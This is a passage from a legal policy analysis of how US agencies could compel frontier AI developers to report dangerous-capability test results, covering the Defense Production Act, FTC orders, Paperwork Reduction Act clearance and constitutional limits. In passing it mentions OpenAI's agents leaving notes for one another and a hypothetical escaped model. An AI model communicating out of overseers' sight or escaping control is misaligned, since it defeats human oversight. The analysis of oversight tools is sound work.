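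On balance, a single survey would probably survive a legal challenge, but an indefinite reporting duty is more vulnerable than Bullock's 2024 analysis suggests. A lawsuit is also more likely now than in 2024. Developers then had little reason to fight a request that resembled their own promises, but Anthropic's relations with the government have since worsened, most visibly over the export controls of June 2026.

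### An authority due to expire on 11 December

The more immediate difficulty is that most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, for periods of months or years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It has not always acted in time, and the powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

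The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the autumn's stopgap funding bill, moved it to 11 December, the day government funding also runs out. The House cleared the bill by 370 votes to 48, as the trade association ASA reported in *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Congress had passed no replacement by 30 November, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March, and some Democrats preferred a date in February. Another stopgap would extend section 705 only if Congress included the DPA in it again.

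It is unclear what would happen to a survey that was under way when the Act lapsed. Section 705 gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But section 717, which sets the expiry date, ends all but a few sections of the title that contains section 705, and section 705 is not among the exceptions. The government could argue that the two-year extension would have no effect if section 705 expired with the rest. A company could answer that Congress listed the sections it wanted to save and left out section 705.

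The ambiguity matters because a company's deadline to answer could fall after the expiry date. If BIS sent the twenty questions on 7 December, the 30 days would end on 6 January, almost four weeks after expiry. The DPA preserves prosecutions and lawsuits over violations committed before a lapse, but a company whose deadline had not yet arrived would not have committed a violation. Most developers would probably answer anyway to stay on good terms with the government, but the one with the worst results would have the strongest reason to contest whether it had to answer.

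A longer renewal is available in the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. For section 705 it would

- raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000;
- raise the maximum fine for leaking it by the same amount;
- bar the President from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information.

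The larger fine would still mean little to a frontier developer. Two changes outside section 705 would help the official more. The bill would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defence, which would strengthen the case for questions about biological weapons. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, with AI first on the list of fields to consider, which would make it harder to argue that Congress never had AI in mind. But the Congressional Research Service describes no change to the requirement that information serve the administration of the Act, so the main legal argument would remain open. No companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August, and H.R. 7688 will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

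### The FTC's two ways of asking

The FTC's powers do not expire. Under section 6(b), it can order companies to file written answers, under oath if it wishes, about their organisation, business, conduct and practices. It does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners vote on the orders, staff study the replies, and the agency may publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

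The FTC has twice used this power to study AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, especially to children and teenagers. Both sets of orders gave the companies 45 days to respond.

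The chatbot study's subject was similar to the official's. The FTC asked how companies test for harm before releasing a product and how they monitor it afterwards. Four of the seven recipients were frontier developers or their parent companies. A similar order about help in attacking computer systems, instead of harm to children, could include most of the official's twenty questions. With only seven recipients, the study also stayed below the PRA's ten-person threshold.

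But a 6(b) order has weaknesses. If a company misses the deadline, the FTC must send a notice of default and wait another 30 days before fines begin, and the fines are only a few hundred dollars a day. The agency can also go to court, which takes longer. FTC staff are mainly lawyers and economists, who would need help judging whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. They could bring in specialists from CAISI, but trade secret rules would affect what the FTC could show them.

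The FTC can issue civil investigative demands when it is investigating possible violations of the law, and they can require documents, written answers and testimony. In October 2026 the agency issued them to two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*; Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). According to a summary of Curi's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC sent the demands on 14 October, and each was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the day the company was pitching its planned share offering (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is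 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC could use consumer law to obtain information about safety tests. If a company tells customers that its model is secure while its own records show otherwise, the FTC may have a case for deception. Poor safeguards that injure consumers may count as an unfair practice. LawAI counts the agency's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI, and the October demands show that the FTC is willing to use them after an incident.

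They are a poor fit for the twenty questions. No customer has bought an unreleased model or read an advertisement for it, so in most cases the FTC would have no deception to investigate. It also has no reason to suspect all six companies of the same offence. An investigation would make the companies more guarded, since each would expect the FTC to use its answers against it. The FTC may share what it obtains with other law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes, which is little use to an official at the Pentagon or CAISI who wants to prepare for a dangerous capability.

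### Subpoenas from Congress

A congressional committee can ask about almost anything on which Congress might legislate, and the Supreme Court has accepted since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that committees may compel private people to answer. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose. An inquiry into dangerous capabilities in unreleased models would easily meet these requirements, since members have already drafted bills about frontier AI. The committee also would not need to show that a law on defence production covers software, because its power to compel answers does not depend on such a law.

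The main weakness of a congressional subpoena is enforcement. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also sue for a court order to comply. Congress once detained uncooperative witnesses itself, but it has not done so since the 1930s. A lawsuit can take months. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for documents about how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused, and although the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, a judge did not order him to comply until that August, ten months after the subpoena.

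A House committee subpoena issued now, in December, would expire on 3 January 2027, before the 30 days were up, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. Senate subpoenas can remain in force because the Senate continues from one Congress to the next.

A committee can also publish what it receives. The Trade Secrets Act does not bind members of Congress, FOIA's exemptions do not apply to them, and the Constitution protects what they say in debate. A committee may promise to keep test results private, but a developer would have little recourse if a member read them out at a hearing. For this reason, most congressional inquiries end in negotiation, with the company offering a briefing instead of documents. An executive branch official cannot order a committee subpoena and could only persuade a committee chair to issue one.

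### A power for the twenty questions

The best choice is a section 705 survey run by BIS. Its purpose is closest to the official's, it covers models that no customer has seen, and BIS can set the 30-day deadline. Commerce has asked AI companies similar questions before. Section 705(d) also gives developers a reason to be candid, since it makes leaking their answers a crime. A 6(b) order has a firmer legal basis, but the FTC's usual 45 days exceeds the official's deadline, and the penalties for not answering are weaker.

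An official outside Commerce could follow the model of the 3D-printing survey, in which another department had the interest in the subject and BIS had the legal power. The official's department and BIS would need to write down a purpose that falls under the DPA, such as assessing whether the country's leading AI developers can supply secure and reliable models for defence and for protecting critical infrastructure. They should also plan a real study, because the BIS rules define a survey as a request that supports one. Questions about cyber capabilities should come first, because their link to defence is clearest, and questions about biological weapons should cover safeguards as well as the capability itself.

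Compulsion would close some of the gaps in a voluntary questionnaire. A company could no longer skip a question or report an average in place of its worst result, and an authorised person would normally certify that the response was complete and correct. A one-off survey would still miss later tests, which only a continuing duty to report, like the one BIS proposed in 2024, would cover.

Because of the expiry date, the official should prepare the survey now and send it once Congress has extended the DPA. Sending it sooner would save only a few days and would give an unwilling company a technical defence. If the DPA lapses and stays lapsed, as it did for weeks in 2025, the official should ask the FTC for a 6(b) study and accept the longer deadline, turning to a Senate committee only as a last resort.

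Even if BIS has a valid power, a company determined to resist can take much longer than 30 days to answer. It could ask for two more weeks, send totals where BIS wanted specifics, wait for a subpoena and then argue in court that the DPA does not cover safety tests. If five developers replied promptly and one sued, the official would still learn which developer to worry about. But BIS may not be able to send the letters right away, because its own rules leave the PRA in force for surveys, and the questions may have to go to OIRA first.

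## Clearing a questionnaire under the Paperwork Reduction Act

Businesses complained about duplicate federal forms in the 1930s. Congress responded in 1942 by requiring agencies to clear their questionnaires with the President's budget office before asking ten or more people identical questions. The PRA replaced that law in 1980, kept the threshold of ten and created OIRA to review the questionnaires. A 1995 rewrite added a second round of public comment. Mechanick, who previously worked in OIRA's front office, traces this history in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025), written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

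Complaints that the review takes too long also go back decades. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the FTC and the Federal Power Commission failed to finish investigations of the oil and gas industries, and critics blamed the budget office. Congress then exempted independent agencies from the budget office's review, although the FTC did not consider the change significant. The PRA brought those agencies back under review but lets their commissioners overrule OIRA by majority vote. BIS cannot overrule OIRA this way because it is part of the Commerce Department, not an independent agency.

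### Whether six companies count as ten

*Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (eCFR, 1995) sets out the budget office's rules for applying the Act. Everyone asked the same questions within any 12-month period counts toward the threshold of ten, and a "person" can be an individual, a company or a state. The rules cover voluntary requests, interview guides and oral questions, so questioning the companies by telephone would still require clearance.

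Six companies is below the threshold of ten, but the agency may have to count others too. It must include any independent organisation to which a recipient can reasonably be expected to forward the questions, including separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates. A developer's own employees and the contractors it hires to help it reply don't count, but an outside firm that tested a model and holds the results might count. The total would reach ten if the six developers forwarded the questions to four such firms or affiliates, or if the agency sent the same questions to four smaller developers next summer.

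Section 1320.3(c)(4) of the rules also presumes that a request reaches ten persons if it goes to "all or a substantial majority of an industry". An agency could therefore need clearance even to write to every member of a three-company industry. On the *Do I need clearance?* page of its online guide for federal staff, OIRA advises slightly more cautiously that such a request "may" need approval.

Whether the presumption applies depends on how the official defines the industry. Hundreds of American companies build AI products, so six are far from a majority. But the official chose these six because they train the most capable models, which few other American companies can do. To justify the questions, the official would have to define the industry narrowly, which would trigger the presumption.

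The rules only "presume" that a request to most of an industry involves ten or more persons, so an agency could try to rebut the presumption by showing that only six companies will receive the questions. The rules "deem" any regulation of general applicability to involve ten or more persons, and that cannot be rebutted. A court might also doubt that the budget office can treat six companies as ten, since the statute requires "ten or more persons". In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

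Few officials would test that argument. The budget office decides which requests fall under the Act, and agency lawyers tend to be cautious. According to Mechanick, an employee can get into serious trouble for wrongly skipping clearance but will almost certainly not be reprimanded for sending an exempt questionnaire through it.

The official's request falls between two recent studies in how clearly it needs clearance. The FTC could plausibly deny that its seven chatbot orders of 2025 went to most of an industry, because many companies offer chatbots. The 3D-printing survey that Newsroom America reported, with about 500 recipients, plainly needs clearance. The official's request has fewer recipients than either study, but they make up a larger share of their industry than the chatbot companies did. It would be prudent for the official to ask OIRA for a written opinion at the start and to plan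 as if clearance were necessary.

### The clearance procedure

For a questionnaire that is not part of a new regulation, clearance has six steps.

1. The agency reviews its own plan. It must explain why it needs the information and how it will use it, and produce a "specific, objectively supported" estimate of the burden on respondents, usually in hours.
2. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments for 60 days.
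3. It considers the comments, revises the questions if necessary and submits them to OIRA. It also publishes a second notice and certifies that the questions are necessary, clear and not needlessly duplicative.
4. The public has at least 30 days to comment to OIRA.
5. OIRA approves the questionnaire, orders changes or rejects it within 60 days of receiving it or of the second notice, whichever is later.
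6. If OIRA approves, it assigns a control number, which the agency must print on the questionnaire. The approval lasts at most three years.

If OIRA misses its deadline, the agency may infer approval under title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents*. OIRA must then supply a control number "without further delay", and the agency may use the questionnaire for up to a year.

The burden estimate for the twenty questions should be modest. The rules let an agency leave out work that companies do anyway in the normal course of business, so the estimate would cover finding the results, having lawyers check the answers and sending them, but not running the safety tests.

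OIRA must also decide whether the agency needs the answers and can use them. It normally refuses to approve a questionnaire that gives respondents fewer than 30 days to write their answers, so the official's 30-day deadline is the shortest it would usually accept. It will not normally let an agency ask for trade secrets without procedures to protect them, or promise confidentiality without a legal basis. A BIS survey can promise confidentiality because section 705(d) of the DPA restricts disclosure. The agency must also show that it could not get the same facts elsewhere, so the official would have to explain what CAISI already knows.

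The approval requirement also makes it hard for an agency to update its questions as AI changes quickly. Once OIRA has approved the questions, the agency cannot make a substantive change without going back for approval. It may ask improvised follow-up questions to clarify an answer. But if a developer reported an unexpected new capability in April, BIS could not add a standard question about it for all six companies until OIRA approved the change.

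Public comments can improve a questionnaire. When BIS proposed its reporting rule for AI developers in 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, made a typical complaint about burden, asking BIS to keep only the questions critical to national security. SIIA (2024) also pointed out that companies count computing operations in different ways, so their figures might not be comparable. An official who sent the twenty questions without consulting anyone could make a similar mistake, such as asking for a "best result" when each company scores its tests differently.

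### The dates for the twenty questions

Suppose the official has finished drafting and the agency publishes its first notice on Monday 7 December 2026.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Agency publishes the 60-day notice | 7 December 2026 |
| Comments close; agency submits the questions to OIRA and publishes the second notice | 5 February 2027 |
| OIRA may decide | from about 7 March |
| OIRA must decide | by about 6 April |
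| Developers' answers are due | about 6 May |

The official would wait 150 days for answers, five times as long as planned. If OIRA decided at the first opportunity, the answers would be due about 6 April, still four months away. Either timeline is possible only if the agency deals with every comment overnight and publishes the second notice on the same day. Publication alone usually takes about three business days after an agency submits a notice.

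In practice, clearance takes longer. Mechanick puts the average at nine months from when an agency has developed a questionnaire to when OIRA approves it, and attributes four or five of those months to the two comment periods. The agency's internal reviews take up much of the rest and can delay a questionnaire more than the public comments do. At the average pace, if twenty questions were ready on 7 December, OIRA would approve them in early September 2027 and the answers would arrive in early October.

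Much can happen in that time. If an agency had published a questionnaire in early May 2026, when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another, and had met every deadline, the questions would have been at OIRA for about a week when the Hugging Face break-in began.

Developers, their competitors and foreign governments can also learn from the notices what American officials want to know. The budget office can waive publication to the extent that publication would defeat the purpose of the questions or endanger confidential information. But questions are rarely confidential in the way answers are, so the official would need to explain why publishing the questions would do harm.

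### What a company can do with an uncleared request

If the Act required clearance for a questionnaire, the rules bar anyone from penalising a company for failing to respond when the questionnaire lacks a valid control number, or when the agency did not explain that a response is unnecessary without one. The company can raise this defence at any time, in agency proceedings or in court.

However, ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a reference page by the federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes attempts to use this defence as unsuccessful "almost without exception". The exceptions appear to be two cases from 1989 and 1990 about people who mined on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations. Courts have rejected the defence where a statute itself creates the duty to report, as the tax code does for tax returns.

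A frontier developer would have a better chance than that record suggests. Section 705 of the DPA allows the government to demand information, but it does not itself require any company to report safety tests. That duty would come from the questionnaire, much as the miners' duty came from the Forest Service's rules. If BIS sent the twenty questions without a control number and a court found that the Paperwork Reduction Act applied, the government probably could not fine or imprison anyone for failing to answer.

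The protection could matter even for a voluntary request, which carries no fine, because the rules define a penalty to include denying or revoking a licence. An official who refused a developer an export licence for ignoring an uncleared questionnaire would therefore break the rules. Given the Defense official's threat of export controls in October, a developer's lawyers might well raise this.

OIRA's *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act* warns that skipping clearance also exposes an agency's later decisions to legal challenge. OIRA may insist that the agency stop collecting the information, and the Office of Management and Budget reports violations to Congress. Developers can still choose to answer an uncleared questionnaire, but the lack of clearance gives a reluctant developer a respectable reason to decline.

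### Faster routes

The simplest alternative is to ask fewer companies. Questions to three of the six would probably fall below both the threshold and the industry presumption, and a request to a single company is generally not a collection of information under the rules. But the official could not then compare all six. Asking the other three a few months later would not help much, because all recipients within a 12-month period count together.

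The official could also write six different letters. The Act covers only identical questions, so a letter to one developer about a weakness that CAISI found in its model needs no clearance. But if the letters asked for the same facts in slightly different words, they would be open to the argument that their questions were identical in substance. Asking for different facts would make the answers hard to compare.

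CAISI can avoid the problem by testing models itself, because the rules generally exclude facts that an agency's employees or agents observe directly, along with related unscripted conversation. Its staff can run a model, watch it exploit a software flaw and ask the engineers in the room how it did so. But they could not use the test to put a standard questionnaire to each developer. CAISI also cannot observe tests that a company ran months ago or models that the company does not share.

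#### Investigations and intelligence

The Act does not apply to an investigation of specific companies. Under the rules, this exclusion begins once the agency has opened a case file, or something equivalent, on a particular party. The exclusion covers the FTC's October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the U.S. Code expressly keeps a general investigation of "an entire industry" under the Act, apart from certain antitrust demands. The official could not avoid the Act by opening six case files on the same day to ask the same twenty questions, unless there were real grounds to investigate each company.

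Congressional committees are not agencies under the Act, so their subpoenas need no clearance either. Committee staff could send all six companies the same questions without waiting for clearance.

The Act also excludes intelligence activities, as defined by a 1981 presidential order. This exclusion depends on the activity as well as the agency, so a survey that BIS designed to assess an industry would not become intelligence work just because the NSA was interested in the results. Intelligence agencies also work under special restrictions when they collect information about Americans and American companies, and answers they collect may be harder to pass on to a hospital. These are drawbacks to having the NSA ask about cyber capabilities, though it might seem the natural agency to do so because it already decides which models count as covered frontier models.

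#### Emergency clearance

An agency head can ask OIRA to approve a questionnaire without the usual comment periods. The answers must be essential to the agency's mission and needed sooner than the normal procedure allows. The agency must also show that waiting is reasonably likely to cause public harm, that something unanticipated has happened, or that the normal procedure is likely to prevent or disrupt the collection or cause the agency to miss a legal deadline.

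The agency proposes the deadline for OIRA's decision. If BIS applied on 7 December and OIRA approved the questions a week later, the developers' answers would be due on 13 January 2027. BIS could use the approval until 5 June, which leaves time for a second round in the spring. Congress extended the limit on emergency collections from 90 to 180 days in 1996; the budget office's rules still set it at 90, but the statute prevails. Collecting information after 5 June would need ordinary clearance, so BIS should start that process when it applies for emergency approval.

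OIRA would have found it hard to refuse such a request in the week after the Hugging Face break-in. It could more easily refuse a request prompted only by general concern about what unreleased models can do. The official's best argument would be that the six developers are likely to release some of the models, or use them more widely internally, before the ordinary procedure ends. That argument would be much stronger with evidence about a particular model, such as a worrying test result from CAISI.

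#### Generic clearance and open calls

A generic clearance covers a series of similar questionnaires. The agency goes through both comment periods once, describing the kind of questions it will ask, and then sends each questionnaire to OIRA without further public comment. According to Mechanick, OIRA reviews each one within ten business days. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) describes the process as one for voluntary, generally low-burden questions that raise no substantive or policy issues. Questions about whether a model can help make a biological weapon do not fit that description, because they raise many such issues.

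BIS may still have something similar. In past years it has held a standing approval for its assessments of industries important to national security, although those surveys are compulsory. If such an approval is in force and OIRA agrees that the twenty questions fit within it, BIS could avoid both comment periods. The approval would also be a natural way to clear the survey of 500 manufacturers.

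The 2024 survey of AI developers, which BIS later called a pilot, must have avoided the ordinary timetable. Commerce was requiring reports within 91 days of President Biden's order, and the two comment periods alone take 90 days. BIS may have used an existing approval or an emergency clearance, or it may have written to so few companies that it thought the Act did not apply.

Neither an open call for comment nor a public meeting needs clearance. Anyone may respond to an open call, and the agency can't require specific information from those who do. Developers would use an open call to explain their testing methods, which could help the official write better questions, but they would be unlikely to volunteer an alarming result about an unreleased product.

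In this case, the official should first ask BIS whether it has a suitable standing approval. If it doesn't, the agency should apply for emergency clearance and publish the ordinary 60-day notice in the same week. Meanwhile, CAISI can keep testing, and the official can send individual letters about anything CAISI finds.

### What OIRA's review is good for

The argument for keeping the review is that OIRA can see problems a single agency can't. For example, Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard both required commercial ships to submit data on arrival and departure, and OIRA noticed the duplication because it reviewed both sets of forms. It also found that 95 per cent of certain vehicle inspection reports came from drivers who had no defect to report. The agency in charge then stopped requiring these no-defect reports.

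Frontier developers could present a similar problem. BIS, CAISI, the FTC and the NSA all have reasons to question them, and each may want slightly different facts about the same test. A developer that receives four overlapping questionnaires will have its lawyers reconcile the answers, which delays all four responses. A single well-designed questionnaire might get the government better information sooner, if OIRA could arrange it within weeks.

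However, Stuart Shapiro, a scholar of regulation whose research Mechanick cites, estimated in 2012 that OIRA improved only a few hundred of the few thousand questionnaires it reviewed each year. Even fewer questionnaires draw public comment. A congressional audit of questionnaires approved in May 2004 found that about 7 per cent of the 60-day notices had drawn any comment, and Shapiro later found comments on 8.7 per cent of active collections.

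These figures are a good argument against making every agency wait for comments that usually don't come. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, where companies and their trade associations follow proposals closely. The twenty questions would probably be among the few proposals that attract useful comments. The official could fairly object to the second round, though, because the developers will already have had 60 days to comment.

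### Proposals to change the Act

Mechanick would keep OIRA's review but remove much of the procedure around it. The Mechanick paper recommends six amendments:

- let OIRA approve questionnaires for up to five years instead of three;
- let agencies skip public comment on continuing questionnaires if they regularly update them using feedback from respondents;
- replace the two comment periods with a single one of 30 days for all other questionnaires;
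- let OIRA waive comment for the same reasons that an agency may skip it when making a regulation, such as when it would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest;
- let OIRA exempt whole categories of questionnaire from requirements that serve no purpose;
- write existing short cuts, such as generic clearance, into the statute.

The single comment period would help the official most. OIRA would have to decide within 30 days after it closed, so a notice published on 7 December would lead to a decision by about 5 February and answers by about 7 March, which is 90 days instead of 150. Mechanick expects the process to shorten by more than that in practice, because agencies would have more reason to cut their internal reviews once the law itself no longer imposed months of delay. Average clearance might then fall from nine months to one or two.

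Under the power to exempt categories, OIRA could let clearly voluntary questionnaires proceed within five business days. The official could then have voluntary answers by mid-January. But Mechanick would not exempt all voluntary requests, partly because people often believe they have to answer them. After the export controls of June 2026, OIRA might hesitate to call a request to frontier developers clearly voluntary, especially one from the Commerce Department.

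Some reformers would instead raise the threshold of ten. Mechanick opposes this, using AI as an example. With a threshold of 50, an agency could demand information from "every major AI company in the United States" without review, and such a demand could be both important and very burdensome. The objection has some force for a long quarterly questionnaire, but less for twenty questions about tests the companies have already run. A limit on the hours a questionnaire may take would distinguish these cases better than the number of recipients does.

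Congress has mostly exempted programmes from the Act one at a time. In *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, Mechanick (2025) counted 56 bills with such exemptions from 2013 to 2018, of which 8 became law, and 241 from 2019 to 2024, of which 16 became law. The share enacted fell from about 14 to 7 per cent, so a sponsor of an AI exemption should not count on passing it as a separate bill.

Mechanick objects that nobody keeps a central list of these exemptions. OIRA cannot spot duplication among questionnaires it never sees, and its public database becomes less complete with each new exemption. An exemption for frontier AI could avoid most of this harm if it required the agency to send OIRA a copy of its questions on the day it used them. OIRA could then point out an overlap with another agency's survey without being able to delay either one.

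Other critics want to repeal the Act. Repeal would remove the delay for every agency, along with the defence for companies that ignore uncleared requests. The executive branch would then need another way to prevent duplication. A President could impose a new White House procedure without Congress, and it could be as slow as the old one. The narrower change to a single comment period is less risky for the official, who would still wait three months for an answer about a model that its developer may be using today.

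## Keeping a demand within the Constitution

Even after OIRA approves a questionnaire, a developer that receives it can argue in court that the demand is unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, limits how much an agency can demand and gives the company a chance to object. The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Both amendments apply mainly to compulsory demands, so they matter most if BIS sends the twenty questions as a survey under section 705 of the DPA.

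### How much an agency may ask for

Police normally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a company's offices, but an agency can order a company to hand over records without a warrant or evidence of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court explained why in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), after a newspaper publisher refused to show its books to the official who enforced federal law on wages and hours. Justice Wiley Rutledge, in an opinion reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism Volume II*, reasoned that nobody had entered the publisher's premises or seized anything, and that the publisher had been free to object when the official went to court for an order. The Court required only that Congress had authorised the inquiry and that the official had asked for relevant records, described clearly and without excess. Vile (2009), in *Oklahoma Press Publishing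 Co. v. Walling (1946)*, points out that newspapers got no special exemption. The only dissenter, Justice Frank Murphy, thought that judicial officers, not administrators, should issue subpoenas.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950) applied the same approach to written reports, which are closer to the twenty questions. The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices. More than four years after accepting their first compliance reports, it gave them 30 days to describe in detail how they were still complying. Two producers refused, and the FTC had no evidence that either had broken the order. The Court ruled for the FTC. An agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or because it wants assurance that there isn't one. Even a request prompted by "nothing more than official curiosity" is acceptable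 if

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant.

A developer might reply that the FTC was checking compliance with the law, whereas no federal law forbids a model to score well on a hacking test. But Rutledge had noted that courts applied the same rule to "general or statistical investigations" authorised by Congress, which fairly describes a BIS survey. If drafted carefully, the twenty questions should easily be relevant and definite enough. BIS's authority to ask them is harder to establish, because it depends on whether section 705 covers safety tests at all. A Fourth Amendment lawsuit would therefore mostly repeat the argument about the DPA.

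A carelessly drafted demand could still fail in court. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the FTC wanted a year's letters and telegrams between tobacco companies and their wholesale customers. The Supreme Court refused to "attribute to Congress an intent to defy the Fourth Amendment" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). A request for "all documents concerning the safety of unreleased models" would likewise be too broad at a company whose engineers discuss safety in thousands of messages a week.

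There is also a limit on what counts as a report. One of the salt companies warned that, if it lost, the FTC could make car manufacturers attach cars to their reports. The Court answered that the FTC's power stopped "considerably short" of that. Asking AI developers to attach their model weights to a survey response would be uncomfortably similar to asking car manufacturers to attach cars.

The salt producers also lost because they had never asked the FTC to narrow or clarify its order. Courts expect a company to try that first. A developer's lawyers would therefore start by writing to BIS with figures for what each answer would cost. BIS could then remove most of the grounds for a lawsuit by agreeing to reasonable changes.

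### The right to object first

Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and an operator who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5–4. It held that the target of an administrative search must have "an opportunity to obtain precompliance review before a neutral decisionmaker". As SCOTUSblog explained, a business must be able to question whether a demand is reasonable before it is penalized for refusing. No judge has to review a demand that the business is willing to meet, and an administrative subpoena gives enough opportunity for review, according to Inside Privacy.

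The rule has exceptions for consent and for emergencies. Officials who needed to know within hours which systems an escaped model had reached would have a good argument for acting without prior review. Another exception covers a few industries with a long history of close regulation. The Court had recognised only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard) when it declined to add hotels. Frontier AI would be a poor candidate because it has hardly any federal regulation.

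BIS's usual procedure mostly satisfies *Patel*, because a company can object when BIS asks a district court to enforce a subpoena. But wilful refusal is also a crime. If prosecutors charged a company for ignoring the survey letter alone, it could argue that its executives faced prison before any judge had looked at the questions. BIS can avoid this objection by stating in the letter that it will seek a court order before anyone faces a penalty, though that would slow enforcement against a developer determined to resist.

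### Reports that recur indefinitely

A company with a continuing duty to report may face a new deadline every month or quarter with no obvious occasion to object, whereas a single survey is one demand it can challenge. Partly for this reason, federal district judge Engelmayer (2019) temporarily blocked a New York City ordinance in January 2019 in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y*. The ordinance required home-rental platforms to send the city data every month about the people who let rooms through them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Who Holds the Keys to Rental Housing Data?*, the data included addresses, contact details, bookings for stays of under 30 days and the fees collected.

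Engelmayer held that the platforms had their own Fourth Amendment interest in these records and had not given it up by answering earlier subpoenas (*Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, Eric Goldman's blog). He wrote that the ordinance was "devoid of any tailoring" (quoted in SDNY Blog) and compared it to sending every platform an identical subpoena each month forever. Fortune (2019) reported that the ordinance also gave the platforms no neutral forum in which to object before each deadline. Before electronic storage, Engelmayer wrote, it would have been "unthinkable" to make an entire industry copy its local customer records every month (quoted in Courthouse News).

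The ruling matters for frontier AI because BIS's 2024 proposal also called for recurring reports with no end date. The proposal would have given developers a week to answer follow-up questions, leaving little time to consult lawyers, let alone go to court.

Still, a developer should not expect *Airbnb* to defeat every reporting duty. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and it never reached an appeals court because the city settled in 2020, replacing the monthly data with narrower quarterly reports. The records in that case described thousands of private individuals, whereas a test score describes a company's own product. Recurring reports are also lawful in principle, since in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court let the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions on an ongoing basis. A scheme for frontier developers would be safer if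 it specified each item, required only changes since the last report, and suspended a deadline while a company's objection was pending.

### When a required answer is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its choice to speak, so it restricts both compelled disclosure and bans on publishing research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls such a ban "a classic prior restraint". *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a judge might apply to a disclosure law.

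By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden.

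Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state services, including abortion. The notices were factual, but the Court said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

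The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law in that case required social media companies to report to the state how their terms of service defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, and to provide statistics on posts they had flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. At the hearing, Judge Milan Smith said California was telling companies "you must tell us basically what you think about each of these things", Gazetteer SF reported. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement.

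#### The ruling on training data

On 4 March 2026, a trial court applied these doctrines to an AI disclosure law in *X.AI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI (now SpaceXAI) argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and violated the Takings Clause by taking its trade secrets without compensation. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) examines the takings claim.

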